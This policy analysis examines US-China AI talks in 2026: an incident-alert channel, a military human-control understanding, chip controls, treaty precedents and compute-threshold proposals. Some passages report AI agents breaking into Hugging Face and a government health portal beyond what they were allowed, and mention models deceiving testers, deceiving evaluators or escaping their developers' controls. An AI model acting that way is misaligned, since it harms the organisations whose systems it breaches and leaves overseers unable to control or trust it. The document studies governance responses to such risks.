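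There is no sign that the negotiators relied on the Lima statement. It created no office, records or regular meetings, and a different American administration took over two months later. The negotiators could also have taken the idea of human control from other sources. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive had required designers of autonomous weapons to allow for human judgement over the use of force. Xi has applied the phrase "under human control" to AI in general, including in a speech at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded, so he could have repeated it in Shenzhen even without the Lima statement.

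The rival explanation is that events in 2026 frightened both governments. In the best-known case, nearly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in July. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, says the shock of such incidents helped interest leaders on both sides.

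This explanation fits only part of the timeline, because the presidents agreed to restart talks in May, before the break-in at Hugging Face. A change of president did not restart them either, because Trump had been in office for almost sixteen months by then. A more likely cause is that new models had become very good at hacking. Singer notes that by May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Bessent was warning about attacks on American banks.

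The incidents explain the alert channel much better, because the channel deals with the kind of event that had just happened, and both governments accepted it soon after playing down the danger. According to ChinaTechNews, Trump had called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media had called warnings from Anthropic's chief executive a scare tactic to help the United States. In May, Cai and her fellow scholar Xiao Qian had both already suggested communication about AI incidents, so the incidents probably made an existing proposal easier to accept.

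They do less to explain the military understanding, because the agents belonged to companies and were not weapons. The Lima statement may have helped by giving both sides familiar wording, but the evidence doesn't show that it did. A written text that repeated Lima's phrase about human control over "the decision to use" a weapon, or an account by a negotiator on either side, would be better evidence.

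### What an incident channel needs before anyone can use it

When an American destroyer hit a Soviet warship in 1967, both governments knew because they owned the ships, but most AI agents belong to companies. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would therefore first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

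The United States has not completed the first step because, as Lee and Hedlin noted, no federal law specifically requires such reports. California requires them, but they go to a state emergency office that has no part in diplomacy with China. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese company's servers, the White House might learn about it from the Chinese government. China is somewhat further along. Since November 2025, it has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. That rule would cover many break-ins, but it was not written for AI and might not cover a model that deceived its testers without damaging a network.

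A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, even under a strict legal duty. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. An alert channel would therefore have carried nothing useful for the first week.

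The second step is hard because people disagree about what is serious. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The choice would matter in practice:

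| Invented incident | Unauthorised access | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| An agent enters a health database and changes nothing | Report | No report |
| An agent breaks into a hospital network and shuts it down | Report | Report |
| A company's own trading agent causes a market crash | No report | Report |

Using both triggers would cover all three cases but produce more reports, and recipients soon stop treating weekly alerts as urgent. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and says any incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons, or similarly critical systems, should quickly reach the two leaders. That implies at least two levels of urgency.

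Liu Chong, a Chinese security scholar, has argued against a single fixed threshold. The invented cases above suggest one reason to agree with him: access and harm are separate scales, so a threshold on one doesn't cover the other. A compute threshold would be an even worse trigger for the channel, because a small model can shut down a hospital and a very large one can run for years without incident. But if the standard is flexible and each government decides case by case whether an incident is serious enough, it can stay silent about embarrassing incidents and later claim that it followed the agreement.

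Triolo also thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. He thinks whether it survives tense periods would depend on how well the governments protect sensitive information. A useful alert might have to include details of how an agent escaped its developer's controls, which would reveal to a rival where those controls were weak.

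The incident channel would therefore most plausibly affect American law. If Congress made reporting AI incidents mandatory because American officials had nothing reliable to send to Beijing, a voluntary international arrangement would have led to a binding national law. The draft Great American AI Act contains such a requirement, but its sponsors published it three months before the two countries agreed on the channel, so the channel can't have inspired it. The channel could still help the draft's supporters make their case.

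Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is more doubtful that talks between the two governments will widen. After the September summit, he said its limited results might already be close to the most the current relationship allows. He thought the United States had an advantage in AI but China was close enough to believe it could catch up, so each side worried that cooperation would weaken its position in the race. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

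The Shenzhen outcome is only a weak test of McGuire's view. The military understanding was new, but it required no disclosure, did not require either side to give up any known programme, and was left out of the written record. A written, verifiable version would count against his view, as would a working incident channel with an agreed threshold.

### Keeping chips out of the talks

Chinese officials had objected to American chip controls in Geneva, and the controls came up again before the September talks. Around the start of September, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) published a post that many readers took as a statement of China's conditions. The Center for American Progress quotes two conditions from it. China wanted a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition". It also wanted the United States to prove that any rules would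 bind American companies equally, by investigating firms such as Anthropic and requiring outside audits of them before asking China to restrict its models.

The think tank argues that the United States had already met most of the second condition. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and Illinois's new law will require independent audits from January 2028. The federal government had also restricted the release of some American models while exempting Chinese models whose parameters are freely available. This reading is generous, because state officials don't speak for the federal government, whose own framework for models was secret. Audits that begin in 2028 would also hardly satisfy a demand made in 2026.

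The first condition is more interesting because Bessent later made almost the same distinction. When CNBC asked how the United States could work with China and still win the race, he replied that the two were very different matters. "We must stay ahead", he said of the race, but agreeing that a human should be involved before any major military operation had "nothing to do with competition".

The two sides seem to want to separate safety from competition for opposite reasons. Bessent's version protects the chip controls, since China can't demand their removal in talks that exclude competition. CCTV's version weakens the case for the controls, because if they are a competitive measure, the United States can't justify them on safety grounds. Cai made a similar complaint in May, when she warned against using AI security as "an all-purpose justification" for restrictions on civilian technology.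 Both governments can endorse the distinction in general and still disagree about whether the chip controls are a matter of safety or competition.

In practice the two governments have mostly kept chip controls separate from their talks on AI. Bessent's September proposal left out chip controls, and the governments agreed on the incident channel within a week. A harder test came on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, when the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules. It had already restricted direct sales of advanced chips to China, and the new measures were meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power on such chips in data centres abroad. China's Foreign and Commerce Ministries objected, and on 17 November Beijing threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead. The summit still took place as planned, and China's summary of it didn't mention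 the chip rules.

The rented chips may matter more to China than the ones it can still buy. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get a licence for, and that they had ordered few, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He took this as a sign that China was trying to build its own. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. If those figures are right, the US would gain little in a negotiation by offering more H200 licences, but might gain a good deal by offering to relax the rental rules. The administration seems unlikely to offer that so soon after introducing the rules.

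The new rules could also make a compute agreement harder to check. If Chinese developers move their training from rented foreign data centres to domestic ones, outsiders will have fewer billing records to compare with a Chinese report.

China did not retaliate in the following week. On 24 November its Commerce Ministry extended a pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that American companies need for chips and military equipment. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* notes that China could have retaliated simply by letting the pause expire. The ministry had said that the chip rules violated understandings between the two leaders, by which it meant the trade truce, but it did not threaten the AI dialogue.

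This restraint is some evidence that talks about safety can survive a dispute over chips. But Xi had other reasons to avoid a quarrel. He wants stable relations before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027, and Trump had just lobbied for the return of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a prominent supporter of selling chips to China. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said Beijing was being patient and still had "many options".

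One of those options concerns AI directly. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that China has proposed its own export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, which its ministries justify as protection against AI escaping control or spreading improperly. If both governments restrict exports in the name of safety, they will find it harder to treat the two subjects separately.

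The same few people also handle both trade and AI. Bessent and He discussed AI during trade consultations, so a breakdown over tariffs or chips could easily end the AI talks too. The trade truce ends on 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi are due to meet before then, at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia.

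## Which clauses keep an agreement narrow, and which let it grow?

The US-China trade truce expires on a fixed date, and the two governments have published no rules for their incident channel. If officials turn either arrangement into a fuller text, they will have to decide how long it lasts, what it leaves open and who can change it. Drafters have standard clauses for keeping an agreement narrow and others for helping it grow, but several have not worked as intended.

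### Setting a dispute aside in Antarctica

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims but reserved the right to make their own. None of these governments would have signed a treaty that weakened its position. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, which twelve countries signed in 1959, let them cooperate without settling the claims.

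Under the article's first paragraph, a country that joins the treaty does not give up its claim, or its refusal to recognise other countries' claims. Under the second, nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can support a claim, undermine one or "create any rights of sovereignty in Antarctica" (United Nations, 1961). Countries also may not make new claims or enlarge old ones. If Argentina builds a research station on land that Britain also claims, the station gives Argentina no legal advantage, so Britain has less reason to object or to build one of its own.

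Territorial claims in Antarctica have changed little, while the rest of the treaty regime has grown. The parties agreed a convention on seals in 1972, another on fish and other marine life in 1980, and a protocol banning mining in 1991. The 1980 convention repeats much of Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, the clause that freezes the claims, so the freeze was extended as the regime grew.

Australia found a way to respect the clause in 2004, when it had to tell a UN commission how far its continental shelf extended. It might have seemed to be enlarging its Antarctic claim if it included the seabed off that territory, or abandoning the claim if it left the seabed out. According to the Australian Naval Institute's *Has Australia’s Antarctic Shelf claim been shelved forever?*, Australia included the area but asked the commission to ignore it "for the time being", and the commission agreed.

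A compute agreement could similarly provide that reports do not affect either government's position on licences or caps. A reluctant government could then sign with less fear that its rival would use the agreement as a legal argument. But the clause would not stop officials from learning how to check reports, or from expecting the next negotiation to start at 10^26 FLOP, because neither depends on legal rights. Drafters can also use the phrase "without prejudice" for the opposite purpose, as in the 1963 test ban, where it kept the way open for a broader treaty.

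### The WTO promise that kept expiring

An expiry date looks like a stronger restraint, because the agreement ends unless its members renew it. In the WTO's *Declaration on Global Electronic Commerce* (1998), ministers promised to "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions", such as software downloads. This moratorium was without prejudice to members' existing rights, and it would expire unless they agreed by consensus at their next conference to extend it. Jose (2026), in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, says it was also unenforceable through the WTO's dispute system.

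The promise not to charge such duties lapsed twice, after conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003 collapsed over other subjects, and members restored it both times. No member ever charged the duties, although Jose thinks this was probably more because they were hard to collect than because of the promise.

Meanwhile, governments were writing the same ban into trade agreements that did not expire. The OECD paper *Understanding the potential scope, definition and impact of the WTO e-commerce Moratorium* (Andrenelli and Lopez Gonzalez, 2023) counted 105 trade agreements with an e-commerce chapter and found the ban in 100 of them. Only 12 of the 100 tied it to decisions at the WTO. One of these was the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which China, Japan and thirteen other countries signed in 2020. It lets each member adjust its practice if the WTO's position changes.

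Some of this was clearly copying. In October 2000 Jordan and the United States agreed to try not to depart from their "existing practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions". This is almost the wording of the WTO promise, which had lapsed at the time. But governments that wanted duty-free digital trade might have banned the duties anyway, and some agreements used a different term, "digital products".

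The expiry date began to matter more as trade moved online. Several developing countries worried about losing tariff revenue and the freedom to protect their digital industries. The need for consensus gave them leverage, and in 2022 India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka threatened to block renewal. The resulting compromise would expire by 31 March 2024 unless members extended it. In 2024 they extended it, but only until their next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first, and the new text did not mention further renewal.

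The conference met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. The United States wanted a permanent ban but was prepared to accept almost five years, while Brazil and Türkiye wanted two years. The chair said "we ran out of time", according to Bloomberg Law's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026). The moratorium expired and had not been renewed by 6 October, when the WTO's General Council ended a two-day meeting without a decision (McLoone, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*, 2026).

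Supporters of the ban had already begun to replace it. On 28 March, 67 members, including the European Union and China according to PCtipp's *Neues Abkommen für den digitalen Handel*, adopted interim arrangements to apply a separate Agreement on Electronic Commerce among themselves. They intend their ban to be permanent, and they settled an old argument by applying it to the content of a transmission, such as a film, as well as to the signal that carries it. In May a coalition of 23 members began applying a similar pledge among themselves. Jose also cites a study of US tariff deals with nine partners. Several of these deals contain a permanent ban, and the United States had sought digital commitments in them by threatening higher tariffs on other trade.

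The expiry date therefore ended the promise among all WTO members, but the ban still spread through replacement agreements with fewer members and stricter terms. The date may have helped, because governments that would have refused a permanent ban in 1998 could accept a temporary one.

The replacement agreement has produced its own dispute about precedent, which suggests that governments can support a rule and still resist the way it expands. At a General Council meeting in July 2026, Pakistan said it accepted the agreement's substance but objected to the group's plan to use WTO staff and institutions without the other members' consent. India warned that this could "create precedents having fundamental ramifications", according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). The United States, which supports a ban on the duties, insisted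 that the deal was not a WTO agreement.

### Does a non-binding form hold an agreement back?

The governments that signed the Helsinki Final Act did not want anyone to treat it as a treaty, so they wrote that it was "not eligible for registration" under Article 102 of the UN Charter, which requires members to register their treaties. The Act's follow-up meetings still led to the stricter Stockholm rules. The Basel Accord was not a treaty either, and it spread around the world.

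Making an agreement non-binding mainly affects who has to approve it. A US president can usually make a non-binding arrangement without a vote in Congress, so legislators have no resolution to attach a demand like Henry Jackson's to. But the next president can abandon it just as easily.

### How the ozone agreements tightened

Agreements designed to grow often begin with a framework convention, in which governments agree on a common aim and regular meetings but leave firm limits to later protocols. To protect the ozone layer, governments first tried to negotiate limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals then used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, but could not agree. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban most CFCs in aerosols, while the European Community preferred to cap production capacity. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore required only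 cooperation, mainly on research and sharing information, and set out a procedure for adopting protocols.

The Montreal Protocol followed thirty months later and required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. The convention had kept the negotiators meeting, but British scientists had reported severe ozone losses over Antarctica two months after the convention was signed, and public alarm may explain much of the speed. A framework does not guarantee strong protocols. The climate convention of 1992 followed the same model and led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which the United States never ratified.

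Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol contains a less common device. The parties can adjust the limits on chemicals already listed, and the new limits bind every party without ratification. To add a chemical, they need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

| | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Change limits and dates for listed chemicals | Add chemicals or new kinds of rule |
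| Vote needed if consensus fails | Two-thirds, now including majorities of both developing and other countries | Two-thirds |
| Who is bound | Every party | Parties that ratify |
| When the decisions of June 1990 took effect | March 1991 | August 1992 |

Suppose an industrialised country used 100 units of CFCs in 1986. Under the original protocol, it had to cut its use to 50 units by 1998. An adjustment in 1990 required it to reach zero by 2000, and another in 1992 brought that date forward to 1996, with exemptions for essential uses. The country had agreed to the adjustment procedure when it joined, so its legislature did not have to ratify either change.

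The June 1990 decisions make a good comparison because the same governments made them at the same meeting, using the same scientific evidence. The adjustment took effect seventeen months before the amendment and bound every party. Countries also took time to join later amendments. The United States did not ratify the 2016 Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons until 2022.

Governments wanted stricter limits because scientists had found that the damage was worse than expected and manufacturers were developing substitutes. With weaker evidence or no substitutes, the parties might never have used the adjustment procedure.

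### A promise to negotiate later

Governments can also promise to negotiate a wider agreement. In 1968 Britain proposed banning biological weapons without waiting for a ban on chemical weapons, which armed forces valued more. The Soviet Union and others objected that separating the two would reduce the pressure for a chemical ban. When the Soviet Union gave way in 1971, negotiators addressed this concern in what became Article IX of the Biological Weapons Convention. It commits the parties to continue negotiating "in good faith" towards an "early agreement" on chemical weapons.

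The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, and the Chemical Weapons Convention followed in January 1993, almost 21 years later. During the 1980s Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and against Iraqi Kurds, and in 1987 the United States resumed making them. Article IX of the Biological Weapons Convention set no deadline for reaching an agreement on chemical weapons and no penalty for delay. The convention provided for a review conference to consider progress on chemical weapons, but the conference could do little more than urge the negotiators on.

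Iraq's attacks and Mikhail Gorbachev's change of policy explain the timing of the 1993 treaty better than Article IX does. The treaty's preamble recalls the article, but diplomats had an obvious reason to cite a promise they were keeping. The Soviets may have been right to worry that a separate biological ban would reduce the pressure for a chemical one. But if governments had insisted on banning both kinds of weapon together, they might have waited another two decades for the biological ban. That ban at least gave other countries grounds to object when they learned that the Soviet Union had been secretly breaking it.

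### Why a compute threshold ages

A compute threshold becomes outdated even if every party complies with it. As researchers improve training methods, developers need fewer operations to produce a model with the same abilities. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that first took C operations will take

C / g^t

after t years. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer could reproduce it after three years with 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. At sixfold a year, it would take 10^26 / 216, or about 4.6 × 10^23. The required compute would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 25 months in the first case and 15 months in the second.

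The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an improvement of about 2.8 times a year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. A threefold yearly improvement is close to the central estimate, and a sixfold one is slightly beyond the fast end. At the slow end, the capability would still take about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP after three years. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research with a similar central figure, equivalent to doubling the available compute every nine months.

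Later work has not removed the uncertainty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models by their test scores and found somewhat faster progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the improvement depends on scale, so small models may have gained far less than the average suggests. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, but the compute needed for skill at hacking or biology may fall at a different rate.

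### Each update reopens the bargain

Governments that agree a threshold is out of date may still disagree about which way to move it. Heim and Koessler estimate that the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, which would make them 64 times larger after three years. A government that wants to cover only the largest models would raise a threshold of 10^26 to 6.4 × 10^27. One that wants to keep covering the original capability would lower it to 3.7 × 10^24, assuming training becomes three times more efficient each year. The two proposals differ by a factor of more than 1,700.

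Each side can also ask for something in return. One government might accept a lower threshold only if the other relaxed its rules on renting chips, and the other government might insist on notice before a training run begins. If they accept both demands, the update widens the agreement.

If the parties fail to agree, what happens next depends on the agreement's text. Under the Montreal Protocol the old limits stay in force, while the WTO moratorium ended. Suppose a reporting agreement is worth 4 units to government A and 1 to government B. If it expires unless both renew it, B can demand a concession that leaves A up to 4 units worse off, and a misjudgement on either side could end the agreement. If the old threshold stays in force instead, B has much less leverage, but the reports gradually become less useful.

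### Who may change the number?

National laws avoid some of this bargaining by letting officials revise the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues note that Joe Biden's executive order gave this power to the Secretary of Commerce, and the vetoed California bill SB 1047 gave it to a state agency. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold, but the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can block the change, normally within three months. The South Korean government can amend its decree without a new law. California's SB 53 is harder to update because only the legislature can change its definitions, though from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year.

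According to Scholefield and colleagues, Heim and Koessler suggest revising thresholds as often as "every couple of months". A legislature could hardly revise them that often, and two rival governments would probably find it even harder. The Montreal Protocol's majority vote would not help them, because a majority in a two-member agreement requires both members.

The two governments could instead agree in advance on a formula, such as lowering the threshold by a factor of three every year. But if efficiency improved sixfold a year, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years. They could also borrow the Montreal Protocol's distinction between adjustments and amendments. A joint technical committee could move the number within an agreed range, say from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, while any change from reporting to licensing would need a new agreement. A government that feared being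 drawn into licensing might accept such a committee, because the committee could change which runs had to be reported but could not require permission for them.

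## When would a proposed AI threshold lead to a broader regime?

A committee that can change a threshold but can't turn a reporting requirement into a licensing requirement would suit governments that want an agreement to stay up to date without expanding in scope. Most published proposals for AI treaties go further. Some begin with a ban, while others start from existing reporting rules and tighten them over time.

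### Where the proposals start

One of the strictest detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

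The chip limit fits the two thresholds. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Sixteen of them would take 18 days to reach the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach the ban threshold of 10^24. The owner of a small hidden cluster could therefore train without the required approval, but would struggle to break the ban.

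Developers passed 10^24 operations some time ago. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24. Under the agreement, people could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale. The United States and China would run it through a council that could admit other countries. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

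That agreement would be broad from the day it took effect, but Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual path to it, which they call hypothetical and do not recommend. In the first stage, the two governments would promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. In the second, they would open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information about their most important systems each year, and give notice of large training runs. Other countries could then join using the same reporting forms. Negotiations on the ban would start only in the third stage. The real talks have not followed this order, since the two governments agreed on an incident channel without announcing any promise about cyberattacks.

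*A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and three co-authors, 2024) also proposes broad rules from the start. It combines a 20-year ban on superintelligence with licences for models above a certain size, and leaves much of the work of building international institutions to later phases. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide cap on training compute, which governments would enforce partly through limits built into the chips.

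The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend is narrower in coverage but strict from the start. Developers above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. A network of AI safety institutes could halt development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The treaty is "conditional" because a halt would depend on that judgement.

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes building an international regime on national laws in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Belfield treats 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard and expects the duties above it to become stricter. Developers who at first only had to give notice of a planned training run could later have to assess its risks, and eventually get approval for it. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would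 harmonise the national rules and eventually inspect data centres. Under a further agreement, only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced chips.

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, wants a common threshold that does not lead to general regulation. Its 2026 report *The Essential Convergence*, as GCSP describes it, suggests a band of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, combined with evidence that a model is far more capable than earlier ones. The rules would cover four risks: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators can't control.

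| Proposal | Threshold in FLOP | Duties at the start | Planned growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 and 10^24 | Approval above the lower figure, ban above the higher | More members; optional stages before the ban |
| *A Narrow Path* | Licences by model size | Licences and a 20-year ban on superintelligence | International institutions |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A single compute threshold | Audits and a power to halt development | Changes as research improves |
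| Belfield | About 10^26 | Notice of training runs | Approval, then international inspection |
| Strategic Foresight Group | 10^26 to 10^27, plus capabilities | Testing and incident reports | None beyond the four risks |

Belfield's proposal is the easiest to compare with events. He wrote in September 2024 that existing structures would "generate their own internal incentives and pressures" for closing loopholes and harmonising standards. Four months later, Donald Trump revoked the order that had required American companies to give notice. By September 2026, according to the Center for American Progress, the US government was running what amounted to a secret licensing system. It had used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks, and had persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of another. Something like Belfield's approval stage had arrived without the notification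 stage, so notification can't have been a necessary step towards it.

The reward he proposed for joining has also lost some of its value. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers would take nearly 80 per cent of China's market for AI server chips in 2026, while the foreign share fell from 34 to 21 per cent. Chinese developers still rent advanced American chips abroad, so access matters to them, but less than if they had no alternative.

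### Talk, but sign nothing

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, advises against formal agreements of any size. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, published shortly before one of the 2026 summits, supports regular talks and crisis channels but says negotiators should avoid binding commitments and verifiable metrics. It argues, with two historical examples, that dialogue can drift into binding limits, and that a country that honours those limits will then lose ground to one that leaves or cheats.

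The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers. Japan withdrew in 1934 and later built without restriction, after the others had spent years designing their fleets around the limits. But the delegates had come to negotiate limits and did not drift into them. The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference in November 1921 with a list of ships to scrap.

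A later part of the same history would have supported R Street's argument better. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, so a narrow treaty led to a wider one. Many Japanese naval officers resented a ratio that allowed Japan only three tons of battleships for every five of America's, and anger over the 1930 treaty helped those who wanted to leave the treaties. As with the unequal launcher limits of 1972, the terms of an early agreement caused trouble later. But Congress also held back the US Navy, because until 1934 it had not authorised all the ships the treaties allowed.

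R Street's other example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union violated by secretly building an enormous weapons programme. Here too, governments had set out to negotiate a ban. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so its restraint did not depend on Soviet promises.

Both cases show the danger of countries defecting from a treaty, which is a different problem from drift. R Street's own model for useful talks, the Washington–Moscow hotline, is evidence against drift. The two governments set it up in 1963 and replaced its equipment several times over the following decades, but it remained a way to send messages.

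In its warning about cheating, R Street argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, since a model's parameter count is a poor guide to its abilities. Most proposals count compute instead, which is a better guide and harder to hide at large scale. More importantly, the warning is much stronger against a cap on training than against an exchange of notices. A government that reports its training runs to a rival that conceals its own gives away information but can keep training. Under a cap, it would also stop training at the limit while the rival went ahead.

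### Should the parties announce that an agreement will grow?

The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to produce a definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI that would "purposefully start narrowly" and could expand over time. It also asked for an emergency line, a working group with a date for its next meeting, a declaration that both countries would share safety research, and a joint statement by the presidents. The two governments announced a dialogue, the month of their next exchange, and an incident channel, but no definition.

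A narrow definition would be easier to agree on. Both governments would probably accept that an AI system that escapes its developer and shuts down hospitals is a security threat. But the think tank also wanted the definition to identify threats that would require the two countries to slow AI development. A government that expected the definition to expand would worry about every later case that might require it to slow down. As in Fearon's model of bargaining, it would have reason to fight over the first version as if it were the final one.

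By contrast, Sundeep Waslekar, president of the Strategic Foresight Group, says the threshold should serve only to prevent the four risks. This should reassure a government that fears general regulation, but two of the risks are vaguely defined. Large-scale manipulation could mean a foreign disinformation campaign or ordinary political criticism, and Beijing and Washington would define it very differently. The other vague risk is that agents behave unpredictably, which almost any capable agent sometimes does. Officials could therefore greatly expand the rules without adding a fifth risk.

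The parties could reduce both problems by listing examples instead of general categories, and by requiring both governments to approve each addition. Such an agreement would probably grow more slowly than the Center for American Progress wants.

### Do regimes almost always begin narrow?

According to the commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), states almost never begin by negotiating a comprehensive regime for a new technology, but start with "narrow, practical risk reduction", as they did in civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance.

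Disease surveillance fits best, although it broadened very slowly. Governments met to discuss quarantine rules in 1851, and their first lasting convention, in 1892, dealt with cholera on ships passing through the Suez Canal. The World Health Organization's regulations of 1969 covered six diseases, and later amendments narrowed them to three. Governments did not extend the rules to international health emergencies of every kind until 2005, after the SARS epidemic.

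Aviation is a poor example of a narrow agreement leading to a broader regime, because the Paris Convention of 1919 was already broad. It covered control of national airspace, aircraft registration, safety certificates and pilots' licences, and it set up a permanent commission.

Governments first tried a broad approach to nuclear energy. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put the most dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it. The IAEA was founded in 1957, and Belfield points out that its earliest safeguards applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later extended them to all nuclear material in most member countries, and the agency sought wider access after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991. The treaty and the discovery in Iraq prompted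 this growth, and the IAEA's staff and procedures made it easier.

Most narrow agreements could fail to grow even if every broad regime had begun as one. Suppose governments sign 100 narrow agreements, of which 10 grow into broad regimes, and make 10 attempts to negotiate a broad regime directly, of which 2 succeed. Ten of the 12 broad regimes (83 per cent) began narrow, but only 10 per cent of the narrow agreements led to a broad regime, compared with 20 per cent of the direct attempts.

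The commentary's examples all come from regimes that grew. They leave out cases such as the agreement on incidents at sea, which stayed narrow, and the American rule on cash reports, which few countries copied. Nobody seems to have counted all the cases, including those that didn't grow. Starting small can still be sensible when no broad agreement is available, because even a 10 per cent chance of growth is better than none.

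### Six conditions for growth

The earlier cases suggest six conditions that make a narrow agreement more likely to grow. These are inferences from a handful of examples, and no study has tested them together, so the predictions based on them below are judgements.

An agreement is more likely to lead to stricter ones if it creates a new way to check compliance, as inspections of medium-range missiles did for the treaty on long-range weapons. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed AI agreements and finds that they focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. It argues that finding hidden chips would be the first task to become unmanageable as thresholds fell. According to research it cites, satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed,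 a centre of that size would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 FLOP but less than three days to reach 10^24. A government could spread a secret run over several smaller sites, but inspectors would still have a reasonable chance of catching one at 10^26 FLOP and a poor chance at 10^24.

Governments also need domestic bodies that can require companies to report. The United States still has no federal rule requiring this. China has binding rules, but The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* explains that they apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China. A company that trained a powerful model only for its own use might fall outside them. The latest framework from China's TC260 committee mentions models that deceive evaluators or escape their test environments, but it is nonbinding guidance.

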